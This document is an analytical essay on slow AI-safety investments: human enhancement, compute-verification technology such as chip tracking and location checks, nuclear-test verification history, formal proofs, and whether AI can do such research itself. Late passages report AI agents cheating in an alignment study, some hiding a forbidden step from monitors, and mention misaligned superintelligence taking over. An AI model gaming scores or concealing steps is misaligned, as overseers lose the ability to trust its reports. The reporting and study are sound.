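Some enhanced people might choose to build more powerful AI. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) found it unclear whether repeated selection would help or hurt. A smarter population might be wiser about AI, but it might also build dangerous AI before anyone knew how to make it safe, because capability research is easier to divide among many people than safety research. Enhancement is a particular problem during a halt on AI development, because a few brilliant researchers could find ways to build dangerous AI with computers too small for governments to monitor.

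In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen replies that good outcomes require more understanding than bad ones. Successful surgery takes skill, but anyone with a knife can injure someone. He therefore expects extra intelligence to help safety more than recklessness. He also thinks smarter AI developers would find it harder to ignore the danger.

Benson-Tilsen also asks whether making people less intelligent would reduce the risk. If not, he says, it would be surprising for today's level to be the best one. This is a useful check on status quo bias, but we can't use it to predict what would happen over the next fifty years. Many of the people building AI today are already very intelligent, and as he admits, clever people can deceive themselves. His argument is strongest if a halt is already in place and most enhanced people support it, because without a halt, a small minority could do a lot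 of damage.

The writer Beren Millidge doubts that enhanced people would share our values at all. He thinks ensuring that they do would be harder than aligning AI, although he expects them to arrive much later, probably in the last decades of this century. *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* replies that people with slightly different genes, growing up in ordinary families, would be much more like us than a new kind of machine. It adds that change would be slower and that no single company could control all the enhanced people. This seems right for modest enhancement but is less certain for extreme enhancement, since nobody knows how people several standard deviations beyond today's range would think.

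One commenter under *New cause area* thought that putting existing ideas into practice was a bigger problem than a lack of intelligence. Another pointed to a charity that reduces lead poisoning, which they said raises children's IQ for less than a dollar a point. If the aim is a higher average, removing lead is a far better use of money than IVF, and it benefits poor children first. The post's author agreed that it sounded excellent but said he cared most about having more people of exceptional ability, because problems such as AI alignment need ideas nobody has had yet.

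That is a strong reason to prefer enhancement only if such people would find those ideas. Intelligence helps in research, but researchers also need good judgement, persistence and a willingness to admit mistakes, and today's polygenic scores for IQ aren't designed to select for those qualities. Benson-Tilsen hopes that some enhanced children will have them by chance, but that depends on the technology first becoming cheap, legal and popular.

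## Verification technology for rules on AI

No step in setting up compute verification takes as long as raising a child, and some of the engineering, manufacturing and diplomacy can happen at the same time. Tools built into new chips take the longest, because those chips then have to outnumber or replace the old ones.

### What a verifier has to establish

Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody may train a very large AI model without first passing certain safety tests. Each country's verifiers would need to know where the other's AI chips are, what they are running, and that no large group of them is unaccounted for. Neither government would accept checks that gave the other its military secrets or its companies' models.

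*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, divides verification into checks on declared and undeclared work. For declared work, the verifier confirms that a model came from the code and data its developer reported, and that it has the required properties, such as a passing score on a test. For undeclared work, the verifier confirms that known data centres are doing only what was declared and that nobody has a hidden one. These checks would apply only to projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, so they wouldn't affect home computers or most businesses.

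Even perfect verification shows only that people followed the rule, not that the rule prevents the danger. Baker and colleagues treat the choice of rules as a separate problem that also needs research.

### Shavit's proposal for inspecting chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out an early scheme for checking large training runs. The chips' built-in software would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer would keep a transcript of each run, including its data, settings and intermediate versions. Inspectors would choose some chips at random, and the developer would show which transcript each snapshot came from. The two sides could then securely repeat parts of the training to check that the transcript leads to the snapshot.

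Random selection means that inspectors don't have to examine every chip. If a forbidden run used a share *f* of the chips and inspectors check *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one that took part is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If a training run used 1% of a developer's chips, checking 300 chips at random gives a 95% chance of including at least one that was used in the run. The number needed is about the same whether the developer has 100,000 chips or ten million. But this works only if the inspectors have a complete list of the chips and the snapshots the chips save are accurate, so Shavit's scheme also requires secure chips and a record of every chip from the factory onwards.

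Shavit described his design as a set of open problems, not something governments could install. He noted that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his scheme needs. Later reports mostly keep his three parts but add ways to monitor chips from outside, which would let governments cover older hardware.

### Where the chips are

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that officials could therefore follow each AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. The paper considers this technically sufficient today when combined with controls on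 transfers and factories, but it doesn't assess the legal and commercial obstacles.

Finding the chips that companies have already sold is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and used public records and satellite images to find the buildings that house 15% of them. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities. Governments with inspectors and access to sales records could find more chips, but any treaty would start with an incomplete list.

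Once a chip is on the list, a location check can show whether it has moved. In one version, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. For example, a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. Real networks are slower than light, so the true distance is usually much less than the limit. Dorsey (2026) says in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that engineers have demonstrated a delay-based check on Nvidia's H100 chips.

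The United States may soon require something like this for exported chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, aims to stop smuggling to China. As drafted, it would allow facility inspections, statements from companies or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* records that a House committee voted 42 to 0 for it in March 2026.

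In early December, congressional leaders agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. It wasn't yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The version from March gives the government up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026) complains in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this deadline is too slow. She also wants inspections to be random or at very short notice, whereas the bill specifies only "periodic" ones.

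The Act would help verify only part of a treaty. It would let American officials look for chips that have gone to the wrong country, but it wouldn't show what any chip was running. China would also have little reason to trust a tracking system designed and run by the United States. Still, the records could be a starting point for a shared register.

### What the chips are running

The simplest evidence comes from records that cloud companies already keep for billing, such as how many chips a customer used and for how long. Software can also infer the type of work a chip is doing from its activity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model when the data centre was cooperating. Nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who is trying to disguise the work, a possibility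 a treaty would have to allow for.

Secure hardware can provide more detailed evidence. A secure chip checks at startup that it is running approved software. It can then sign a certificate stating, for example, that a particular model produced a particular answer. Some leading chips already offer related features, called confidential computing, which let customers process data without showing it to the machine's owner. Baker and colleagues warn that researchers with small budgets have broken leading companies' hardware security several times, and that flaws in a chip usually can't be fixed after manufacture. If a flaw meant replacing the chips, four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

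Developers could also prove facts about their work while keeping their models secret. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describe a method that works roughly as follows:

1. As the developer's chips work, hardware produces a commitment to the data involved, which is a short string that matches that data but doesn't reveal it.
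2. The developer later sends the data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both governments have helped to build and secure.
3. Computers there check that the data match the commitment and run the agreed tests.
4. The verifier learns whether the developer followed the rule, but never sees the model.

Either confidential computing or new devices in the data centre's network could produce the commitments. Using both would give each side a second source of evidence if it distrusted the first. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes using network devices to fingerprint everything that enters or leaves a group of AI chips. That would provide evidence about declared and undeclared work in a known data centre, but it can't reveal a hidden one.

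Sensors can check a data centre's total computing, because a centre that does more than it has declared should use more electricity than expected or finish its declared work more slowly. Ansari found no published study of how often power measurements would wrongly indicate AI training. Without that figure, governments can't know how many false accusations to expect. Baker and colleagues expect estimates of total computing to be imprecise, so they suit a rule that can tolerate a small amount of unreported computing.

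Evidence can also come from people, and the methods for gathering it are the closest to ready. Inspectors can visit data centres and interview staff, and governments can reward whistleblowers. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for one version of Gemini. However, the number of witnesses could fall as AI takes over more of the research, so this evidence may be weakest when the stakes are highest.

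### How ready the methods are

| Method | State in late 2026 | What is missing | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of new chips | Technically feasible, according to Koopmanschap and Barten | A way to trace chips already sold | Could start now |
| Location checks | Demonstrated on H100s | Use on a large scale | Up to a year after enactment, under the US bill |
| Existing confidential computing | Available on some leading chips | Evidence that it resists government hackers | Part of a system that Harack and colleagues think could work in a few years |
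| New meters inside chips | No working prototypes, according to sources Ansari cites | A secure design that chipmakers adopt | 1.5–4 years to develop, then 4 to spread |
| Network recorders and sensors | Small pilots | Reliable analysis, known error rates and mass production | Perhaps several months for simple devices, a few years for a full system |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Usable now | Evidence of how reliable they are | Little preparation |

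Harack and colleagues judge overall that rules on what data centres compute can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. They also suggest that external devices might take only several months. The two estimates are compatible because a working device is only one part of a system that rival governments would trust. Both sides would also have to inspect the device's design and manufacture, make sure it can't spy on them, build the neutral data centre and test everything against skilled attackers.

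Some of that work has to happen in sequence. Baker and colleagues recommend starting with development and pilot projects, then bringing in world-class teams to attack the results, and only then manufacturing the devices in large numbers. More money could pay for several designs at once, but developers can't fix flaws until the testers find them.

The first pilots began recently. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the British engineering company Amodo, describes a system the company is building around a rack of Nvidia H200s. Devices record the traffic between machines, and other computers repeat some of the work to check whether the results match. The start-up Lucid Computing is running tests on H100 servers, with a government-funded team that tries to break the methods and publishes its successes and failures. These accounts come from the developers, so the team's published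 results will be better evidence than the announcements.

Another early test, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), measures the electric current in an H200 to compare training, everyday use and non-AI work, including training done during supposedly everyday use. Such data could eventually provide the missing error rates. But results from one machine may not carry over to a data centre, which has thousands of chips made at different times and running different software.

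Research funding was tiny until recently. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of devices, and another $2–10 million expected in 2025 for hardware mechanisms more broadly. The total is at most about $14 million, while Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions. Baker and colleagues found that most of the open problems were receiving little or no work in early 2025. An extra few million dollars could therefore give governments a tested design significantly sooner, though installing it would cost far more.

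### How quickly a new chip feature spreads

A feature built into new chips protects nothing on the day it is invented. Suppose every chip made from now on has it, no old chips retire, and the total stock grows by a factor *g* each year. The old chips make up a share *g*^−*n* of the stock after *n* years, so the covered share is

1 − *g*^−*n*

| Growth factor | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years |
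|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 31% | 52% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 56% | 80% | 91% |
| 2.3 | 57% | 81% | 96% | 99% |

These growth factors are illustrative. Ansari cites a report by Aarne and colleagues for the estimate that chip meters would take four years to spread, which makes sense if the stock of chips grows quickly. For 90% of chips to have the meter after four years, the stock would have to grow by a factor of about 1.8 a year. Growth can be faster during a boom. Baker and colleagues cite estimates that Nvidia shipped half a million H100s in 2023 and 1.5–2 million in 2024, so the number in existence grew at least fourfold. The H100 was one popular new product, though, and the whole stock probably grew more slowly.

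The covered share rises faster when old chips are retired. If the stock grows by 20% a year and 15% of the old chips retire each year, the covered share after four years is 75%, compared with 52% with no retirements. New chips are also more powerful than old ones, so they make up a larger share of total computing power than of the number of chips.

The formula implies that a halt on AI would slow the spread of chips with verification features. If a government stops data centres from expanding, coverage rises only as old chips are replaced. A treaty signed before these features had spread would have to rely on external devices, inspections or switching off the older chips. Someone who wants a halt in the 2030s therefore has a reason to add the features now, while companies are still buying chips in large numbers.

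Including development time, new chip meters take 5.5 to 8 years. If transformative AI has a 5% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't already arrived, the meters have a 66–75% chance of being ready before it does. If the yearly chance is 10%, that falls to 43–56%. An external system that takes three years has an 86% chance of being ready in time at the 5% rate and a 73% chance at the 10% rate, and engineers can start with that system and replace it later.

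### What happened with nuclear tests

Governments have spent decades building verification technology before. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to discuss how to detect secret nuclear tests. They designed a worldwide system with more than 150 monitoring stations. Explosions in the atmosphere were fairly easy to detect, but underground ones were harder because scientists had to distinguish them from the thousands of earthquakes that seismographs also pick up. Within months, data from new American tests suggested that the Geneva experts had been too optimistic about detecting underground explosions.

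The United States responded with Project Vela Uniform, a research programme run by the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency. It funded basic seismology and a global network of more than a hundred standardised seismographs, which let scientists in different countries compare measurements of the same event. The programme also advanced earthquake science.

The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, partly because seismographs couldn't yet reliably identify smaller explosions. The other reason was political. Inspectors could have visited suspicious sites, but the United States wanted about seven visits a year and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three.

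After that, the science advanced faster than the politics. By the early 1980s, some seismologists were saying publicly that they could verify a ban on all but very small tests. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites. Governments opened a treaty banning all nuclear tests for signature in 1996, 38 years after the Geneva meeting. It still hasn't entered into force because several countries that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, haven't done so. Its monitoring network is operating anyway and has detected North Korea's tests.

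Better seismology meant that when the Cold War ended, negotiators didn't have to start by asking whether verification was possible, although it didn't produce a treaty by itself. The 1963 treaty also shows that governments can ban what they can check and leave the rest for later. An AI agreement could similarly begin with large declared data centres.

The comparison understates one difficulty with AI. An underground explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, whether or not the country responsible cooperates, but a training run sends no such signal. Verifying an AI treaty would therefore depend much more on access to the other side's buildings and machines.

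### Technical delay and political delay

American chip tracking shows how different the two kinds of delay can be. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America reports that Bill Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that of course they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't confirm his account. But at the end of November, the company announced it would require some foreign cloud providers to use its own tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

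If Congress passes the Act in December 2026 and the government takes the full year allowed, the requirement will begin about two years and seven months after the bill's introduction. Much of that delay seems to be political. A scandal about Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese spy finally increased support for the bill, not an advance in engineering. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) noted in November that the Trump administration had discussed the chip bills with lawmakers without endorsing them.

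As with regulators, preparing before politicians are ready can save years. Suppose the technology takes six years and the politics eight. If engineers start now, a verified agreement is possible in eight years, but if they wait for politicians to agree, it takes fourteen. At a hazard of 5% a year, the chance of having the agreement in time is 66% if they start now and 49% if they wait. Working early could also shorten the political delay, since governments are more likely to consider an agreement they know they can check. If no agreement ever came, some of the tools could still help a country enforce its own laws, but the rest of the engineering would be wasted.

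Some verification methods don't need advanced technology. Ord told Wiblin that when the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to reduce the number of bombers that could carry nuclear weapons, each side could cut its aircraft in half on the runway and separate the pieces, so that the other side could see from above that they would never fly again. He suggests that rivals could similarly destroy equal numbers of AI chips. He thinks people who dismiss verification after less than a day's thought are giving up too early, because the bomber idea took a long time to find and needed governments willing to destroy something they had already paid for.

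Destroying chips would prove that those chips were gone, but the other side would still want to know how many were left. Bombers on a runway are easier to count than chips inside a building. Equal cuts can also have unequal effects. If one country has ten million chips and its rival has one million, destroying half a million each would eliminate 5% of the first country's stock and 50% of the second's. The idea is promising as a way to build trust or deal with a known number of disputed chips, but it doesn't remove the need for good records.

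### Machine-checked proofs of safety

Governments could know everything a chip ran and still not know whether the resulting system is safe. They currently rely on tests to judge safety, but tests can only sample the system's behaviour. A mathematical proof could cover every case.

In formal verification, an engineer writes a precise claim about a program, such as that it never reveals a secret key. A person or an AI then writes a proof, and a small, well-tested program checks each step. People relying on the proof don't need to trust whoever wrote it, but they do have to trust the checker and agree that the claim captures what they care about. The method works for some important software, including seL4, the core of an operating system. seL4 had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and the proof took about twenty person-years.

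The Safeguarded AI programme, set up by the British research agency ARIA, aims to extend this approach to the actions of powerful AI. For a task such as balancing a power grid, people would build a mathematical model of the grid and specify unacceptable outcomes, such as a blackout. The AI would have to prove that its plan kept the risk of those outcomes below an agreed limit, and a gatekeeper would block any plan without such a proof. People would not need to understand how the AI works, because the proof is about the plan.

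The weak point of a safety proof is its model of the world. A proof about a grid is only as good as its description of the grid, which may leave out a faulty switch or an unusual storm. For a well-understood machine, engineers can test the description against reality. For an AI that advises a government or negotiates with people, nobody knows how to write down all the important facts, or even a complete definition of harm. Proofs are therefore much more likely to help with AI in narrow technical roles than to show that a general-purpose system is safe.

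Baker and colleagues describe formal verification as slow, expensive and hard to apply to complex systems, but they think progress in AI could reduce its cost. AI that can write proofs reduces the labour involved, and this work is unusually safe to delegate because a wrong proof fails the check. Automating proofs doesn't help people choose the right claim to prove or build an accurate model of the world, though, so these become the slow parts if AI does most of the proving.

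Compute verification may benefit first. The software inside a network recorder can be short and have a clear purpose, such as recording the traffic faithfully and sending nothing else. Baker and colleagues list formal verification as one way to test such designs. A proof that both governments could check would give them a reason to trust the device without trusting its makers, though they would still have to confirm that the physical device matched the design.

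### Whether late arrival helps verification

If transformative AI comes late, engineers have more time to find flaws. Baker and colleagues think it may also be feasible to replace insecure chips with new ones in that time. Governments could begin with interviews and external devices, practise on less sensitive agreements, and then move to more precise checks inside the chips.

But the problem also gets harder with time. Ansari says hardware controls are practical partly because so few companies make advanced chips, and warns that the opportunity to use such controls may end in about the time it takes to develop the most useful mechanisms. The opportunity wouldn't last longer if AI arrived late, since more countries might learn to make chips in the meantime.

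The computing power needed to break the rules may also fall over time. At the threefold yearly fall that Scher and colleagues reported, a system that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 of the same chips in four years and about two in ten years. The trend may well slow before then. If it doesn't, rules based on monitoring large collections of chips will stop working long before the 2040s.

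Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden data centres to fail first, because small ones look like ordinary buildings. Tracking new chips holds up better, since officials follow each chip individually. Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about verification overall. They deliberately assume that AI methods will improve quickly and that developers will be able to train models across many small data centres, but still think their proposals are workable. The disagreement is partly about scope, since a country can monitor known small data centres well without being able to find undeclared ones.

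Delay does the most harm to chip records. If a register starts now, officials will have about 20 million older chips to trace, going by Epoch AI's count. If it starts in five years and the stock grows by only 20% a year, they will have about 50 million, minus any that have been retired. Better sensors may arrive in the 2030s even if no one hurries, but by then investigators will find it much harder to work out who bought a chip in 2027 and where it went.

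## Whether AI will do the slow work itself

AI could design those sensors, and perhaps do much of the other slow work too. If AI will soon do decades of research in a few years, a ten-year project started now may finish after AI could have done the same work in months. It would then seem sensible to leave almost everything to AI except making the AI safe.

### The case for deferral to AI

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the research effort of AI systems could grow about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. The estimate is based on two trends: companies run models on 2.5 times as much computing power each year, and the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. In the paper's model, a century of technological progress would fit into ten years if total research effort grew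 about 600-fold over that decade.

MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and a shortage of equipment. Their conservative forecast is still a thousand times higher, even though it assumes that the largest training runs have stopped growing. But the forecast growth starts only once AI can do almost all the thinking that human researchers do, which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect within two decades and perhaps one. Until then, people remain the bottleneck for whatever AI can't do.

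Someone who accepts this forecast might conclude that only alignment needs work now, because a misaligned superintelligence would take over and make all other preparation useless, while an aligned one could solve the other problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work should wait. For example, if AI is about to transform drug discovery, searching for new drugs by hand will help only until it does. They also see little value in preparing now for nanotechnology, beyond having a few people develop expertise.

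They think other work can't wait because some dangers will come before superintelligence. A small group could use less capable AI to seize control of a country, and any superintelligence that came later would then work for that group. A regulator has to be able to inspect AI companies before this happens.

Some opportunities will also disappear. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and the last major agreement on outer space has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. The United States and China could agree in advance that whichever builds superintelligence first will share power with the other. MacAskill and Moorhouse think both would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one country has built superintelligence, it has no reason to sign. Each side would also want to check that the other was keeping the agreement,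 which is a reason to develop verification methods early.

Finally, superintelligence might not shorten some time lags by much. Treaties take years to negotiate, politicians serve fixed terms, and people need time to learn. If technology advanced ten times as fast as it does today, a four-year term of office would cover as much technical change as forty years do now.

These are much better reasons to train researchers, build regulators and develop verification than to pursue germline enhancement. An aligned superintelligence would remove the main reason to want enhanced researchers, and a misaligned one would act before they grew up. The case for enhancement therefore depends on superintelligence arriving late, and it is strongest if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody could safely rely on AI to solve alignment.

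### How much research AI could do in 2026

AI did best in 2026 on research tasks with a clear score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known alignment problems, such as deception and flattering users. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour and used the score to choose its next attempt. The copies kept making new attempts for up to 48 hours.

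The best methods reduced all ten problems, including on a test the agents hadn't seen. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy scores. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person, so letting them try many more ideas would be cheap.

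In a second experiment, a weaker model worked on a stronger one, which is closer to what deferral would require. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. Both figures are Anthropic's own and cover only the ten problems. Chen and Kirchner's team warns that more serious failures may appear only when AI works for days at a time, which would make each experiment much slower.

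Agents did much worse on questions that had no score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference. One asked whether researchers can measure and control a chatbot's personality traits by changing its weights. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors then reviewed the results.

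The agents did all the engineering, including fixing their computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with reasonable ideas but tested them on small or artificial datasets, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers rejected every draft, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They left more than half of their model budget unspent. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems when it tried one of the questions.

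Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and Kapoor's team acknowledges that some of its leading members doubt that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and it couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model. Even so, the contrast with Chen's study is informative because both studies used the same model. The model could search for a good answer when a test scored its attempts, but it was poor at deciding which question or experiment was worth pursuing.

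Ordinary work inside AI companies falls between these extremes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern". The company defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. But people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and people still set the research priorities.

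These are OpenAI's own preliminary measurements, and an AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded. The number of hours agents run is also a poor measure of how much useful research they do. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028, but says it can't assume that safety research will keep pace with AI's abilities. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that existing data may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. Anyone planning to leave safety work to AI needs that information, because faster safety research may not help if AI's dangers grow even faster.

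### Whether AI research can speed itself up

AI research could accelerate without more people or chips if each improvement made the next one easier to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express the condition as

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

where *a* is the percentage change in the rate of new discoveries when existing algorithms become 1% more efficient, *b* is the change when AI becomes 1% more capable, and *c* is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms become 1% more efficient. In most industries *a* is well below 1, because discoveries get harder to find. AI's own contribution, *b* × *c*, would have to make up the difference.

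Cunningham and Althoff's team measures AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating by itself only if a one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on the speed-ups that engineers report, they estimate that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think it is rising.

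The 9% is a rough estimate. It relies on people's reports of their own productivity, which range from 1.4–2 times in a survey of technical workers to about four times in an Anthropic document. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call its calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. The estimate doesn't refute MacAskill and Moorhouse, since their conservative forecast doesn't depend on such feedback. But it suggests that AI research in 2026 still depended on growing numbers of people and chips.

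Faster AI research also may not speed up other fields as much. Cunningham and his colleagues point out that AI could become much better at improving algorithms without improving as much at other economically valuable work. A system that can train better language models might still be of limited help to a biologist growing human eggs or a diplomat negotiating inspections.

### Which steps AI can shorten

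Every slow investment includes some work that AI could speed up and some waiting that it probably couldn't.

| Investment | Steps AI could shorten | Steps that would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Training researchers | Tutoring, programming, reviewing drafts | Developing judgement, earning colleagues' trust |
| Regulators and scientific bodies | Drafting rules, designing tests, analysing incidents | Elections, parliamentary votes, court cases |
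| Germline enhancement | Finding genetic variants, designing editing tools, planning experiments | Growing cells, pregnancy, childhood |
| Compute verification | Designing devices, searching for flaws, analysing sensor data | Making and replacing chips, building trust between rivals |

If AI makes a share *s* of an investment's lag *k* times as fast, the new lag is

*L* × [(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*]

where *L* is the original lag. This is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to work out how much a faster part speeds up a whole computer. The slow steps set the limit, however capable the AI is.

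Germline enhancement would take decades even with very capable AI. Suppose repeated embryo selection needs 15 years of research and another 26 years before the first children turn 25. If AI does the research ten times as fast, the total falls from 41 years to 27.5, and even instant research would only reduce it to 26. AI could in principle help more by finding a way to enhance adults, but researchers would still have to test it on people.

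If AI made development ten times as fast, verification features in new chips would take a little over four years instead of 5.5 to 8, and nearly all of that time would be spent waiting for the chips to spread. Trust would be harder to speed up, because a government may be even more suspicious of a device designed by a rival's AI. Engineers on both sides would therefore want time to examine it, though machine-checked proofs could help with the software.

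AI can help a legislature draft a law, but it can't bring forward an election or make politicians agree. Negotiations took up much of the three years the EU needed to pass its AI Act. AI could also help train a new regulator's staff on simulated cases, but that wouldn't show companies or courts that the regulator can defend a real decision.

Researchers' training may be easier to shorten than it looks. If a trainee needs to run six projects to develop good judgement, and AI cuts each project from six months to three, the apprenticeship falls from three years to 18 months. But trainees learn partly by making mistakes and working out what went wrong. If AI does all the difficult parts for them, they may finish more projects but learn less from each.

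### Why AI could make slow investments more valuable

People who rely on AI for research still have to decide whether to believe the results. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that these judgments could be badly wrong even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. Alignment research includes many tasks with no clear standard of success, and AI may make systematic errors on them that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then be confident that their next model was safe when it wasn't.

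The 2026 experiments show why checking takes skilled people. The agents in Anthropic's study proposed 1,601 methods, and examining each for an hour would take one person about 200 working days. Anthropic used AI monitors instead, which found cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4%, though nobody knows how many they missed. In most of the 39, the agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in some it had tried to hide a forbidden step.

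AI could do more of the checking as it improves. In the conference-paper experiment, AI reviewers noticed many of the flaws that the human experts later criticised. But the AI reviewers weighted serious and minor flaws about equally, and since both papers were bad, the experiment couldn't show whether they would recognise a good one. The human reviewers had spent months on the same questions, and a funder can't produce such expertise at short notice.

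According to The Decoder, human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If AI produces ten times as much research and the number of competent reviewers stays the same, they must either check a tenth of the share they check now or give each result a tenth of the attention. Training more reviewers therefore becomes more valuable as AI improves, at least until people have good reason to trust AI to check its own work.

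Institutions that work well could become more valuable for the same reason. AI might produce an excellent test for dangerous models, but someone still has to decide whether to adopt it and then make companies use it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that rules in Britain and the United States make it hard for officials who handle sensitive work to use the most powerful models. Governments that want AI's help in a crisis need to change those rules and train their staff beforehand.

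### What happens if AI progress stalls

Leaving slow work to AI looks worst if transformative AI comes late because progress has slowed. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI progress will be closer to steady than exponential, because adding more agents and computing power also brings more waste and repetition. Shortages of electricity, chips or money could slow progress too. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because it sees no sign of one so far, though its *When AI builds itself* also says that AI able to design its own successor isn't inevitable.

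If AI progress stalls, AI might help with programming and drafting for decades without being able to run a research project. People would then have to do most of the slow work themselves, but they would have time to finish it. If AI instead improves fast enough to compress a decade of research into a year, transformative AI has probably already arrived, since doubling the global rate of technological progress is enough to count. Slow projects therefore tend to get more help from AI when they have less time to finish.

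This can mislead a funder. Suppose a project would take people 15 years without AI. The funder thinks fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and expects AI to speed up the project from 2032. The dates in the table are for the start of the year, except the last, which is late 2036.

| AI progress | Speed-up from 2032 | Transformative AI arrives | Project finishes if it starts in 2027 | Project finishes if it starts in 2032 |
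|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5 times | 2033 | 2034 | 2035 |
| Slow | 1.25 times | 2043 | 2040 | 2044 |
| Average of the two | 3.1 times | 2038 | 2035 | 2036 |

If the funder waits until 2032, the project finishes too late whether progress is fast or slow, even though planning with the averages suggests it will finish more than a year before AI arrives. Starting in 2027 doesn't help if progress is fast, but the project finishes with three years to spare if progress is slow. This example assumes a long project. A two-year project could start in 2032 and still finish in time either way. Deferral is a reasonable plan for short research tasks that AI is likely to do well, but a poor one for long projects that matter mainly if AI comes late.

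The link is weaker if AI comes late for another reason. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that society will adopt AI slowly, researchers could have excellent AI tools for many years before the wider world changes much. Funders could then leave more analysis and design to those tools. A halt would instead keep general-purpose AI at roughly the level it had reached when the halt began. People could keep using it to tutor students or draft laws, but they couldn't count on a much better system to finish the slow work.

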